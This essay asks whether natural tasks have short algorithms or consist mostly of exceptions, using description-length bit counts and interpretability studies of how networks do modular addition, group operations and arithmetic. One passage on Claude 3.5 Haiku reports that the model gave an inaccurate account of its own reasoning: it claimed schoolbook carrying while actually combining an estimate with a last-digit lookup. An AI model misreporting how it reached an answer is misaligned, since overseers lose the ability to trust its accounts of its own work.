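# Do natural tasks have short algorithms, or do they consist mostly of exceptions?

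## What it means for a task to have a short algorithm

Algorithmic information theory measures how complicated an object is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A task can be measured in the same way, by the length of the shortest program that performs it. Addition has a very short program. A child who learns a table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying can add numbers that nobody has added before. Looking up a telephone number by surname in a village directory has no such program, because the surname doesn't determine the number. A person or machine has to store the list to answer correctly.

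Most tasks that people do, and most that they now train neural networks to do, consist partly of rules and partly of exceptions. (A neural network is a program with a very large number of numerical settings, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples.) English, for example, has a grammar but also irregular verbs. Researchers disagree about the proportions, partly because they measure different things.

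### Targets, rules and lists

The *target* is whatever a learner has to reproduce. It may be a function, such as addition, or a probability distribution, such as the one over the next word in a text. A student who has memorized the answers and a student who understands the method have the same target, even though they have learned different things.

Broadly, an algorithm is any step-by-step procedure, including looking up a name in a list and reading out the number beside it. Zaremba (2016), in the thesis *Learning Algorithms from Data*, defines an algorithm more narrowly as a function whose shortest program is small. This is closer to what people mean when they ask whether there is an algorithm for something. Similarly, a *compact algorithm* is a procedure whose description is far shorter than a list of its answers.

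A *heuristic* is a rule that gives or favours the right answer on only some inputs. For example, experiments described in *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) suggest that fielders catch a ball by fixing their gaze on it, starting to run, and adjusting their speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This takes less computation than solving the equations of the ball's flight, but it works only if the ball is already high in the air, and other situations need other heuristics. A *bag of heuristics* is a collection of many heuristics whose separate contributions add up to an answer, with no single procedure that covers all inputs.

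In long lists, a few items tend to occur very often and a great many occur rarely. The frequencies often follow a *power law*, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Here, the item of rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α. If α = 1 and there are a million items, the thousand most common account for 52 percent of all occurrences, and the other 999,000 account for the remaining 48 percent. Rare items that together make up a large share are called the *long tail*. A learner that relies on listing items can cover about half the occurrences with the first thousand, but must list about a thousand times as many to cover the rest.

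A long tail of rare cases does not by itself mean that a task needs a long algorithm. Almost all pairs of ten-digit numbers have never been added, but the carrying rule works for every pair. A task is *irreducibly long-tailed* only if its shortest usable description is mostly a list of separate items.

### Counting the bits

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and halts, however long the program runs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where U is a fixed universal computer, p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No general procedure can calculate K, but any working program gives an upper bound.

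Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that the shortest programs for the same data in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, which does not depend on the data. This is because a program in one language can run in the other if a translator of fixed length is added. The bound is of little use for small samples, because a constant of a few thousand bits can be much larger than the quantity being measured.

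Real data seldom follow a rule exactly, so the more useful tool is the *two-part code*, a description made of a model and then of whatever the model leaves unexplained:

total length = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model

The description length of data D is L(D) = min over H of [L(H) + L(D | H)], where H is a candidate model. If H assigns the data a probability P(D | H), the second term is −log₂ P(D | H). *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who both have the inputs. Alice sends Bob a model, then whatever else he needs to recover the true outputs. A richer model takes more bits to send but leaves less to correct, and the best model minimises the total. In Grünwald's example, a table of heights and falling times can be sent as the heights, the coefficients of Newton's law, and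 the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones.

A telephone directory is an example of weak regularity. Suppose a village has 1,000 subscribers with seven-digit numbers. An arbitrary seven-digit number takes log₂ 10,000,000 = 23.3 bits, so the list takes about 23,300. If every number in the village starts with the same three digits, Alice can send those digits once, using about 10 bits, and then use 13.3 bits for each subscriber's last four. This saves about 10,000 bits, but nearly all of the remaining 13,300 are still needed to list the subscribers' individual digits.

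### A table of 113 by 113 entries

Modular addition, a standard task in machine learning experiments, is small enough to work out in full. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 113. Sums wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12, so 60 + 60 gives 7. Both inputs run from 0 to 112, so a square table with 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, each a whole number below 113, lists every answer. A table of the same size could instead be filled with random numbers, or with the results of a rule with some mistakes among them.

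Start with noise. Each entry is one of 113 equally likely values and costs log₂ 113 = 6.8202 bits, so the table costs

12,769 × 6.8202 ≈ 87,087 bits.

Almost no random table can be printed by a program much shorter than the table itself, because each program prints at most one table and there are far fewer short programs than tables. Programs that save 20 bits or more can print only about one in a million of the possible tables.

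Now let each entry be the sum of its row and column numbers modulo 113. A program in the language Python prints the table:

```
for a in range(113):
  for b in range(113): print((a+b)%113)
```

That is 60 characters, or 480 bits at eight bits a character. A more efficient encoding would shrink it further, but 480 is already far smaller than 87,087.

Finally, let the table follow the rule except at 500 random places, where the entry is some other number. Alice sends the program and then the corrections. Bob needs to know which 500 of the 12,769 entries are exceptional, and then what stands in each. An exception can take any of the 112 values that the rule does not give, so the costs are

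- positions: log₂ of the number of ways to choose 500 entries from 12,769 ≈ 3,039 bits
- values: 500 × log₂ 112 = 500 × 6.807 ≈ 3,404 bits

which makes about 6,440 bits on top of the program. The probability formula gives nearly the same figure. Let the model state that an entry obeys the rule with probability 12,269/12,769 = 0.961, and otherwise takes each of the other 112 values with equal chance. A regular entry then costs −log₂ 0.961, or 0.0576 bits, and an exception costs 11.48 bits. The 12,269 regular entries come to 707 bits and the 500 exceptions to 5,741, for a total of 6,448.

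| Contents of the table | Bits for the model | Bits for the data given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random entries | almost none | 87,087 | 87,100 |
| The rule | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| The rule with 500 exceptions | 480 | 6,440 | 6,900 |
| The rule with 6,384 exceptions | 480 | 56,200 | 56,700 |

(The totals leave out the short instructions that tell Bob how to read the corrections.)

With 500 exceptions, the rule gets 96 percent of the entries right and takes up about 7 percent of the description. The task is therefore mostly rule when measured by cases, but mostly exceptions when measured by bits. The length of the description also depends on how much error is allowed. A learner that can be wrong on one entry in 25 needs only the 480 bits for the rule, while one that must get every entry right needs more than fourteen times as many.

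In the last row, half the table consists of exceptions, yet the rule still saves about 30,000 bits over a plain list. Finding a rule that saves many bits in a natural task is therefore little evidence that the whole task has a short algorithm.

### Four questions about one task

Someone who calls language or vision "simple" or "a mass of special cases" may be talking about any of four things: the length of the target's shortest description, the length of the shortest description that also produces predictions quickly, what a trained network has learned, or what researchers have managed to read from that network. These can differ widely for the same task.

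The length of the shortest description depends only on the target, not on the learner. Theorems about learning often assume that a short description exists. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove that if a simple program generated the data, then the shortest neural network that fits a sample will, with high probability, also do well on new cases. Testing whether a number is prime is one of their examples. The result depends heavily on the premise that the program is simple. On a random table, the shortest network that fits the entries seen does not help predict the others. The theorem also concerns the shortest network, which training may not produce.

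A task can have a short algorithm that is too slow to use, because Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on running time. Consider a cryptographic generator that stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits. With unlimited time, a predictor without the key could try every key until one reproduced the digits so far, and a program for that search takes only a few lines of code. But a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a *compute-bounded predictor*, which gets a fixed amount of computation for each prediction, cannot use that program. Finzi and colleagues prove that the digits look almost perfectly random to such a predictor, on the usual assumption that secure generators exist. They use *epiplexity* to mean the length of the model in the best two-part code under a time limit. Allowing more time can shorten the best total description but never lengthen it.

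A task can have a short algorithm that a network trained on it has not learned. A 60-character program can do modular addition, but when Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on 30 percent of the 12,769 input pairs, it soon got all of those right while failing on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

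Training sometimes fails to find a short algorithm that exists. Shaw and colleagues built by hand a network with a short description that solves an algorithmic task, and checked that their measure of description length favours it. Standard training methods, started from random weights, failed to find such solutions. If training yields only a long solution, that is therefore rather weak evidence that no short one exists.

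Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network. When the results look messy, researchers may be studying the network at the wrong level, or the computation itself may be messy. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) describes an experiment that applied the tools of neuroscience to the microprocessor of an old Atari games machine. The experimenters switched off single transistors and watched the games, but they learned very little about how the chip works, even though it does nothing except run programs.

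### Program synthesis or a bag of heuristics

Furman uses the chip to defend the broader hypothesis that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, succeeds because it performs a workable form of *program synthesis*. On this view, training searches for simple programs that explain the data, where a program is any solution composed of simple pieces that each operate on only a few inputs. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which predicts by considering every possible program and giving shorter ones more weight. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and Furman proposes that training reaches similar results by a different method, but says the hypothesis still lacks a formal statement because no one has defined what a "program" is in a space of continuously varying weights.

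In the discussion under the essay, Furman separates two conditions that must both hold. The learner must have a bias towards simplicity, and real-world tasks must tend to have simple solutions. The second condition concerns the world rather than the network, and Furman grants that it still needs an explanation.

There is an argument that natural tasks must have something like short algorithms. A standard result is that approximating an arbitrary smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε requires at least on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures how smooth the function is. With a hundred inputs, an error of one tenth and r = 1, that is 10¹⁰⁰ parameters. Networks of practical size learn tasks with far more than a hundred inputs, so the functions they learn cannot be arbitrary. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the tasks have short algorithms, because a network with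 a trillion (10¹²) parameters is 88 orders of magnitude below the bound and still has room for an enormous list of exceptions.

A task can also have compositional structure without having a short algorithm. Poggio (2026) argues in *A Perspective* that any efficiently computable function can be written as a composition of functions that each take few inputs. Looking up a number in a directory, for example, is efficiently computable and can be written as a chain of small steps of the form "if the name is this, give that", but the chain is as long as the directory.

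*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, states the opposing position most plainly. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function", such as a logical test, a piece of arithmetic or a lookup, that a network learns from its training data. The first claim, "all there is", is that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of how networks compute, with perhaps a thousand to a million heuristics at work each time a network processes an input. The second claim, "all you need", which the author holds with less confidence, is that learning many heuristics, and how to combine them, is enough to reach and surpass human-level general intelligence.

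"All there is" is a claim only about networks, so it could be true even if every target had a short exact program that networks fail to learn. "All you need" is also partly about targets, since it implies that heuristics can handle whatever general intelligence requires, but it leaves open whether something shorter would do the same job.

The post acknowledges its main weakness, which is that anything decomposes into heuristics if the bag can be arbitrarily large. It also warns of a streetlight effect, in which interpretability researchers recover simple heuristics more easily than complex data structures, so their published findings will overstate how common heuristics are. The post uses "bag" loosely, since its heuristics do more than vote, and the outputs of one layer feed the heuristics of the next. This makes its account hard to distinguish from Furman's, in which simple pieces feed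 other simple pieces.

The 60-character program for the table and a set of 12,769 separate lookups both break down into simple functions. The clearest way to tell them apart is to count the pieces as the number of cases grows. Replacing 113 with 1,000,003 adds 12 characters to the program but increases the number of lookups to about a trillion.

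## Modular addition and other group operations: a short exact solution

The numbers in modular addition, like the hours on a clock, form a *group*, which is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the same set and satisfies three laws. The placement of brackets doesn't change the result, so (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). One member, the identity, leaves any member it is combined with unchanged, just as adding twelve hours leaves the hour on a clock unchanged. Every member has an inverse that undoes it, just as adding nine hours undoes adding three.

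In many groups, unlike in clock addition, the order in which two elements are combined can change the result. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form a group called S₅. Swapping the top two cards and then moving the top card to the bottom gives a different result from doing these in the opposite order. The full table for S₅ has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, slightly more than the table for addition modulo 113.

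### Adding by turning angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds. It was a small *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, and it had no information about the order of the numbers. To the network, 37 and 38 were two arbitrary symbols. For each symbol it stored 128 adjustable values, called an *embedding*. Training arranged the symbols in circles, and the rest of the network added them by rotation. For addition modulo p, the steps are:

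1. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and turn a and b into the angles 2πka/p and 2πkb/p. The embeddings hold the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Add the angles. The identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y give the cosine and sine of the total from the four stored values.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). If c is right, the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1. If c is wrong, the score is lower.
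4. Do the same for several values of k, add up the scores, and pick the c with the highest total.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, which is 1 modulo 7. For k = 1, the number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. Together they make 411.4 degrees, or 51.4 after removing a full turn, and that is where 1 sits. The scores for k = 1, 2 and 3 are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
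|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer gets −0.5. For a wrong answer, the seven angles for k = 0 to 6 are evenly spaced round the circle, so their cosines add up to zero. The k = 0 term is always 1, so the other six add up to −1. Since k and 7 − k give the same cosine, the terms for k = 1, 2 and 3 add up to half of that.

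One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than the best wrong answer. Modulo 113, a single cosine gives them scores of 1 and 0.9985. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, these give the right answer a score of 5 and the best wrong answer a score of about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation and found that a weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output made the network markedly worse. Deleting everything else reduced its error by 70 percent, so the rest of the output had been making its answers worse.

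The network also developed the rotation method well before its accuracy on new pairs jumped. It memorized its training examples in the first 1,400 passes and built up the method over the next 8,000. The jump came when *weight decay*, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorized answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalized. Small weights are only a rough proxy for a short description, but here both favour the rule over a list of memorized answers.

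### From angles to matrices

Multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime is addition with the symbols in a different order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except zero. Multiplying 6 by 5 means adding their exponents, 3 and 5, to get 8, which is 2 modulo 6. The answer is 3² = 2, and 30 is indeed 2 modulo 7. Networks trained on multiplication appeared to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the way researchers had analysed the networks. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the analysis finds a few clean frequencies in a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113.

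No reordering can do the same for S₅, because the order in which its members are combined can matter, while adding angles gives the same result in either order. Matrix products can also depend on order, so matrices can replace the angles. A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each member g so that the matrices multiply as the members combine: ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). For the clock, ρ(a) can be the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by 2πka/p. For S₅, the 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates form a representation. None of them changes the sum of the coordinates, so one dimension carries no information, and removing it leaves 4 × 4 matrices. These form an *irreducible* representation, meaning one that does not split into smaller representations. S₅ also has a one-dimensional representation, which is 1 for rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others.

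Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks trained on group operations use these matrices. On their account, the network turns a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. If c is right, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The trace of a rotation by θ is 2 cos θ, so on a clock this score is twice the cosine in step 3.

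### Pizzas and cosets

Researchers disagree about how the networks get from the two inputs to the combined result. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found that some of them did not seem to add angles. When the researchers fixed the network's attention, the part that can multiply information from the two inputs, the network appeared to take the midpoint between a and b inside the circle and work out which slice of the "pizza" it fell in. The score becomes

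|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When a and b lie opposite each other, this distance is zero and the midpoint doesn't determine the answer. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have different answers, but the midpoint of each pair is the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, which fail on different pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a trained network, it got 32.8 percent of the pairs right, and with three circles it got 91.4 percent.

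Each circle is therefore a heuristic, and the network is a small bag of them, so "algorithm or bag of heuristics?" is a poor question to ask about it. Its solution is compact because a few circles, all built from one formula, cover thousands of pairs.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that there are two methods. They examined networks of both types, including ones that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the same disc of midpoints in the supposed clocks as in the pizzas. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. If they are right, step 2 needs revising, but the circles and the cosine scores remain.

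The disagreement over S₅ was sharper. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment of Chughtai and colleagues and concluded that the network works by elimination. For example, it might check whether two successive rearrangements take the card in place 5 to place 1. If the first moves that card to place m, and the second moves the card in place n to place 1, then the card from place 5 reaches place 1 only if m = n. A *neuron*, a unit that adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, can test this. It assigns 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible values of n, and the same numbers with opposite signs to the values of m, so the total is zero exactly when m = n. A positive total rules out all 24 rearrangements that take card 5 to place 1, and a partner neuron with every sign reversed does the same when the total is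 negative. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, and together they distinguish all 120 rearrangements.

A set like those 24 is a *coset*, a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the larger one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed how cosets and representations fit together. The 4 × 4 matrices of S₅ act on five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix only rearranges these vectors. The neurons track where the vectors go, so each neuron belongs to one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. Each neuron also gives the same value to all the rearrangements that send a vector to the same place. Those rearrangements form a coset.

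Wu and colleagues then tested each explanation by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Over 100 networks trained on S₅, the coset explanation alone never guaranteed anything above zero. The combined explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, many of which did not fit the pattern it describes. Nearly all the networks still answered the whole table correctly, so a network can match the short rule on every input without containing a neat copy of it.

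### Which representations training finds

A group usually has several irreducible representations, and a network can use some or all of them. S₅ has two four-dimensional ones, and networks learn one much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues explain this by the size of the smallest set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. That set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

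Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, studied networks that combine a sequence of k group members instead of two. They proved that a two-layer network starting from weights close to zero learns one irreducible representation at a time, if neurons stay with a representation once they have begun to learn it, as they did in the experiments. The order depends on how strongly the input encoding expresses each representation and on the representation's dimension n. If the encoding favours none of them, a representation with real-valued matrices pulls neurons towards it during training with a strength proportional to 1/n^((k−1)/2). In S₅, the pull of a one-dimensional representation is then twice that of a four-dimensional one when k = 2, and sixteen times when k = 5.

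The same work shows how much the length of a solution depends on the network's architecture. To add k numbers modulo 113 exactly, a two-layer network of the type Marchetti and colleagues analysed needs (k + 1) × 2^(k−1) × 56 neurons, which is 336 for two numbers and 315,392 for ten. A recurrent network, which takes in one number at a time and reuses the same weights, needs no more neurons for ten numbers than for two. But Marchetti and colleagues constructed the recurrent solution by hand, and they have only partial evidence that training finds it.

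He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, returned to combining two group elements. They proved that, from almost any random start, each neuron in a two-layer network settles on a single irreducible representation (along with its complex conjugate, if that is different). For groups where order doesn't matter, they also worked out how a large number of such neurons produce an answer together. Each neuron's contribution to the scores is biased, but the biases cancel when the contributions are added. Apart from a constant, for inputs a and b, the right answer gets a score of 2, while a + a and b + b each get 1. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the network gives 2 to the right answer, 1, and 1 each to 6 and 3.

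In the experiments of He and colleagues, more neurons settled on high-dimensional representations than on low-dimensional ones, which looks like the opposite of what Marchetti and colleagues found. The results probably differ because the two teams measured different things from different starting points. Marchetti and colleagues derived the order in which representations appear when the weights start near zero, and the preference they found for low dimensions is weak for pairs. He and colleagues counted neurons whose weights started at full length, and such random weights start out stronger in the larger matrices of high-dimensional representations. Both teams trained on every possible input, so neither proof explains how a network that has seen 30 percent of a table fills in the rest.

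### One symmetry and a list of names

All these solutions are short because the whole table, unlike a telephone directory, follows one symmetry. Adding 1 to both a and c doesn't change whether a + b = c is true, so each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place. Other groups have a similar regularity, since combining a with g on the left, or b with g on the right, combines the answer with g on the same side. In the idealised network of Wu and colleagues, the scores have exactly this symmetry, so a single run is enough to check all 14,400 entries.

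Part of the solution is still a list. The embeddings of Nanda and colleagues' network contain 113 × 128 = 14,464 values, more than the number of entries in the table. Most of this is redundant, because five frequencies need only ten values per symbol, which a formula can supply. But the formula does not determine which symbol stands for which number. If someone renamed the 113 numbers at random, a network of this kind could learn the table just as easily, but a full description would have to include a list matching the new names to the numbers. That list takes log₂(113!) ≈ 612 bits, more than the 480 bits of the Python program for the table. Together, the list and the program still take little more than 1 percent of the 87,087 bits for a random table.

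With larger numbers, the key, which lists the names, makes up nearly all of the algorithm's description. Modulo 1,000,003, the program is still under 600 bits, but a key to arbitrary names takes about 18 million. The algorithm is still compact, because a random table of the same size takes 20 trillion bits. Ordinary numerals don't need such a list, because ten digits and a rule about their places are enough to name every number.

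## Adding numbers and tracking an Othello board: a short rule carried out by many partial ones

Ordinary addition is a little harder than addition on a clock, because a carry in one column can cause a carry in the next. In 77,778 + 22,222, the units make 10, and the carried 1 turns each remaining column in turn from 9 into 10, giving 100,000. The schoolbook procedure is still short, because it repeats the same step in each column from right to left, however long the numbers are.

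The board game Othello also has a short rule. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. To update the board after a move, a program starts at the new disc and walks over the opponent's discs in each of the eight directions. If a walk ends at one of the player's discs, the program flips every disc it passed. It does this forty times to work out the board after forty moves.

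Some networks add numbers and track an Othello board almost perfectly, but researchers who looked inside them have mostly found many partial rules instead of a loop.

### One sum decided by votes

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four general-purpose language models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3) do arithmetic. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or, in these models, whole numbers up to a few hundred or a thousand. The prompt "226 − 68 =" is four tokens and the answer, 158, is a single token, so the model has to produce it in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

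To find which components mattered, the researchers used *activation patching*. They ran a model on 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted from 158 towards 38. In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Layers of neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer. This circuit accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance. In each of those later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, were enough.

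Nikankin and colleagues then mapped how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and compared the maps with a set of simple patterns. Some neurons respond when one of the numbers, or the answer, falls in a certain range, such as 150 to 180. Others respond to a remainder, for example when the first number is even, or to particular digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units. A few respond when the two numbers are equal, and some neurons for division respond to a handful of unrelated answers. The researchers counted a neuron as matching a pattern if at least 60 percent of the problems that most strongly activated it fitted the pattern, and 91 percent of the neurons matched at least one.

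Many of these neurons add a little to the score of every answer that fits their pattern. A simplified example is 47 + 85 with four rules, each giving one vote to every number it favours:

| Candidate | From 120 to 149 | Even | Remainder 2 when divided by 5 | Divisible by 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **132** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| 122 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 142 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
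| 147 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 162 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 133 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Four rules are enough to add 47 and 85, and none of them needs a carry. Both numbers are odd, so the sum is even. Their remainders when divided by 5 are 2 and 0, so the sum has remainder 2. Their remainders when divided by 3 are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, so the sum is divisible by 3. A number in the forties plus a number in the eighties lies between 120 and 138. Only 132 satisfies all four rules, because the numbers that satisfy the three remainder rules are 30 apart and the range contains only 19 numbers. Without the rule about 3, both 122 and 132 would fit.

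Real networks have many overlapping rules, so losing one does less damage. When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. Silencing neurons from all the patterns that applied to a given problem did much more damage. In Pythia, silencing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers conclude that the unordered combination of heuristics explains most of the models' accuracy, though the 96 percent figure is for the whole circuit, not the heuristics alone.

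They also looked at why the smaller Llama sometimes fails. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The model had enough rules, but some were too weak or did not fire when they should have.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers traced the circuits using only problems that the models solved, and GPT-J solved just 23 percent of the additions in this bare format. It is also easy for a neuron to qualify as a heuristic, because the catalogue contains many possible ranges and remainders, and a neuron can match one of them even when 40 percent of its strongest responses fall outside it. A neuron that computes something more regular could therefore be classified as a heuristic.

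### The waves behind the rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more regular method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They studied sums of numbers below 100, with prompt instructions that raised GPT-J's accuracy to 80.5 percent. They describe each model's representation of a number a using nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first value gives a straight line and the others give circles, which together make a helix. On their account, the models combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b and read the answer from it, much as small networks do modular addition by rotation.

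They tested this by replacing GPT-J's real activation for a number with a helix reconstructed from the nine values. The real activation raised the score of the right answer by 8.3, the helix by 7.2, a general-purpose summary of the same size by 6.1, and a polynomial by 3.1. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one.

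The two accounts are more compatible than they look. A neuron that takes in cos(2π(a + b − 3)/10) and passes on only high values will fire when the sum ends in 3 or a nearby digit, so it would be catalogued as a digit rule. A wave of period 100 looks like a range rule on sums below 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons were mostly waves in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods, and that fitted waves gave about 75 percent of the performance of the real inputs. One formula with a few settings per neuron therefore generates a good part of the bag, which makes the bag shorter to describe than a list of unrelated rules. The formula probably does not generate all of it, because Nikankin and colleagues also catalogued remainders after division by 3, 7, 11 and 13, which none of the four periods produces, and they regard the waves as only part of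 the mechanism.

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum near 92. The other looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, in what amounts to a memorized table to find that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

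The component for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When researchers replaced this component with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. *A Geometric Calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. In both cases, the network reuses partial rules for addition instead of learning a separate list of answers for every context.

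### What mistakes reveal

A good bag of rules and the exact procedure give the same answer to most sums, so correct answers are poor evidence of which one a model uses, and mistakes are more informative. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. The short rule is to convert both to the same unit and compare. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close.

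In one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Base, the best predictors of the preferences in close cases were two yes-or-no cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. When one metric length was less than about 1.6 times the other, a weighted sum of the two cues explained 76 percent of the variation in the model's preferences, while the true ratio of the lengths explained 2 percent. The ratio was bound to explain less in these cases than elsewhere, because it varies little among them. But a model that converted the units first would not favour an answer because its unit is metres. This result is better evidence for a bag of heuristics than a catalogue of neurons would be, because the cues predict which questions the model gets wrong.

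Whether a model gets a calculation right can also depend on how the problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They found a small set of neurons that the models used in all three formats. When a model failed in one format but succeeded in another, copying the activity of these neurons from the successful run corrected over 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. The successful run had already found the answer, though, so the copying may have just transferred that answer. The result shows that the formats share a final stage, but not that the failed run was close to succeeding.

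de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found less sharing when they spelled the numbers out. Across 13 models, the median accuracy was 87.4 percent for sums in digits, 36.4 percent for the same sums in English words and 6.8 percent in Italian. Only about 15 percent of the combined top units for digits and English words belonged to both sets. The models with more overlap did better in English, and an item that barely engaged the digit circuit almost always got a wrong answer. The two results can both be right, since Naganna and colleagues picked out their neurons on problems that the models had solved. For a program, number words would add only a short dictionary to the description of addition. These models seem to have the adding part but often fail to connect the words to it.

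### Longer numbers

When a sum takes up several tokens, a model that writes it from left to right must choose the first digits before the later ones, even though the first digits may depend on a carry from the far right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that language models handle this with a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead.

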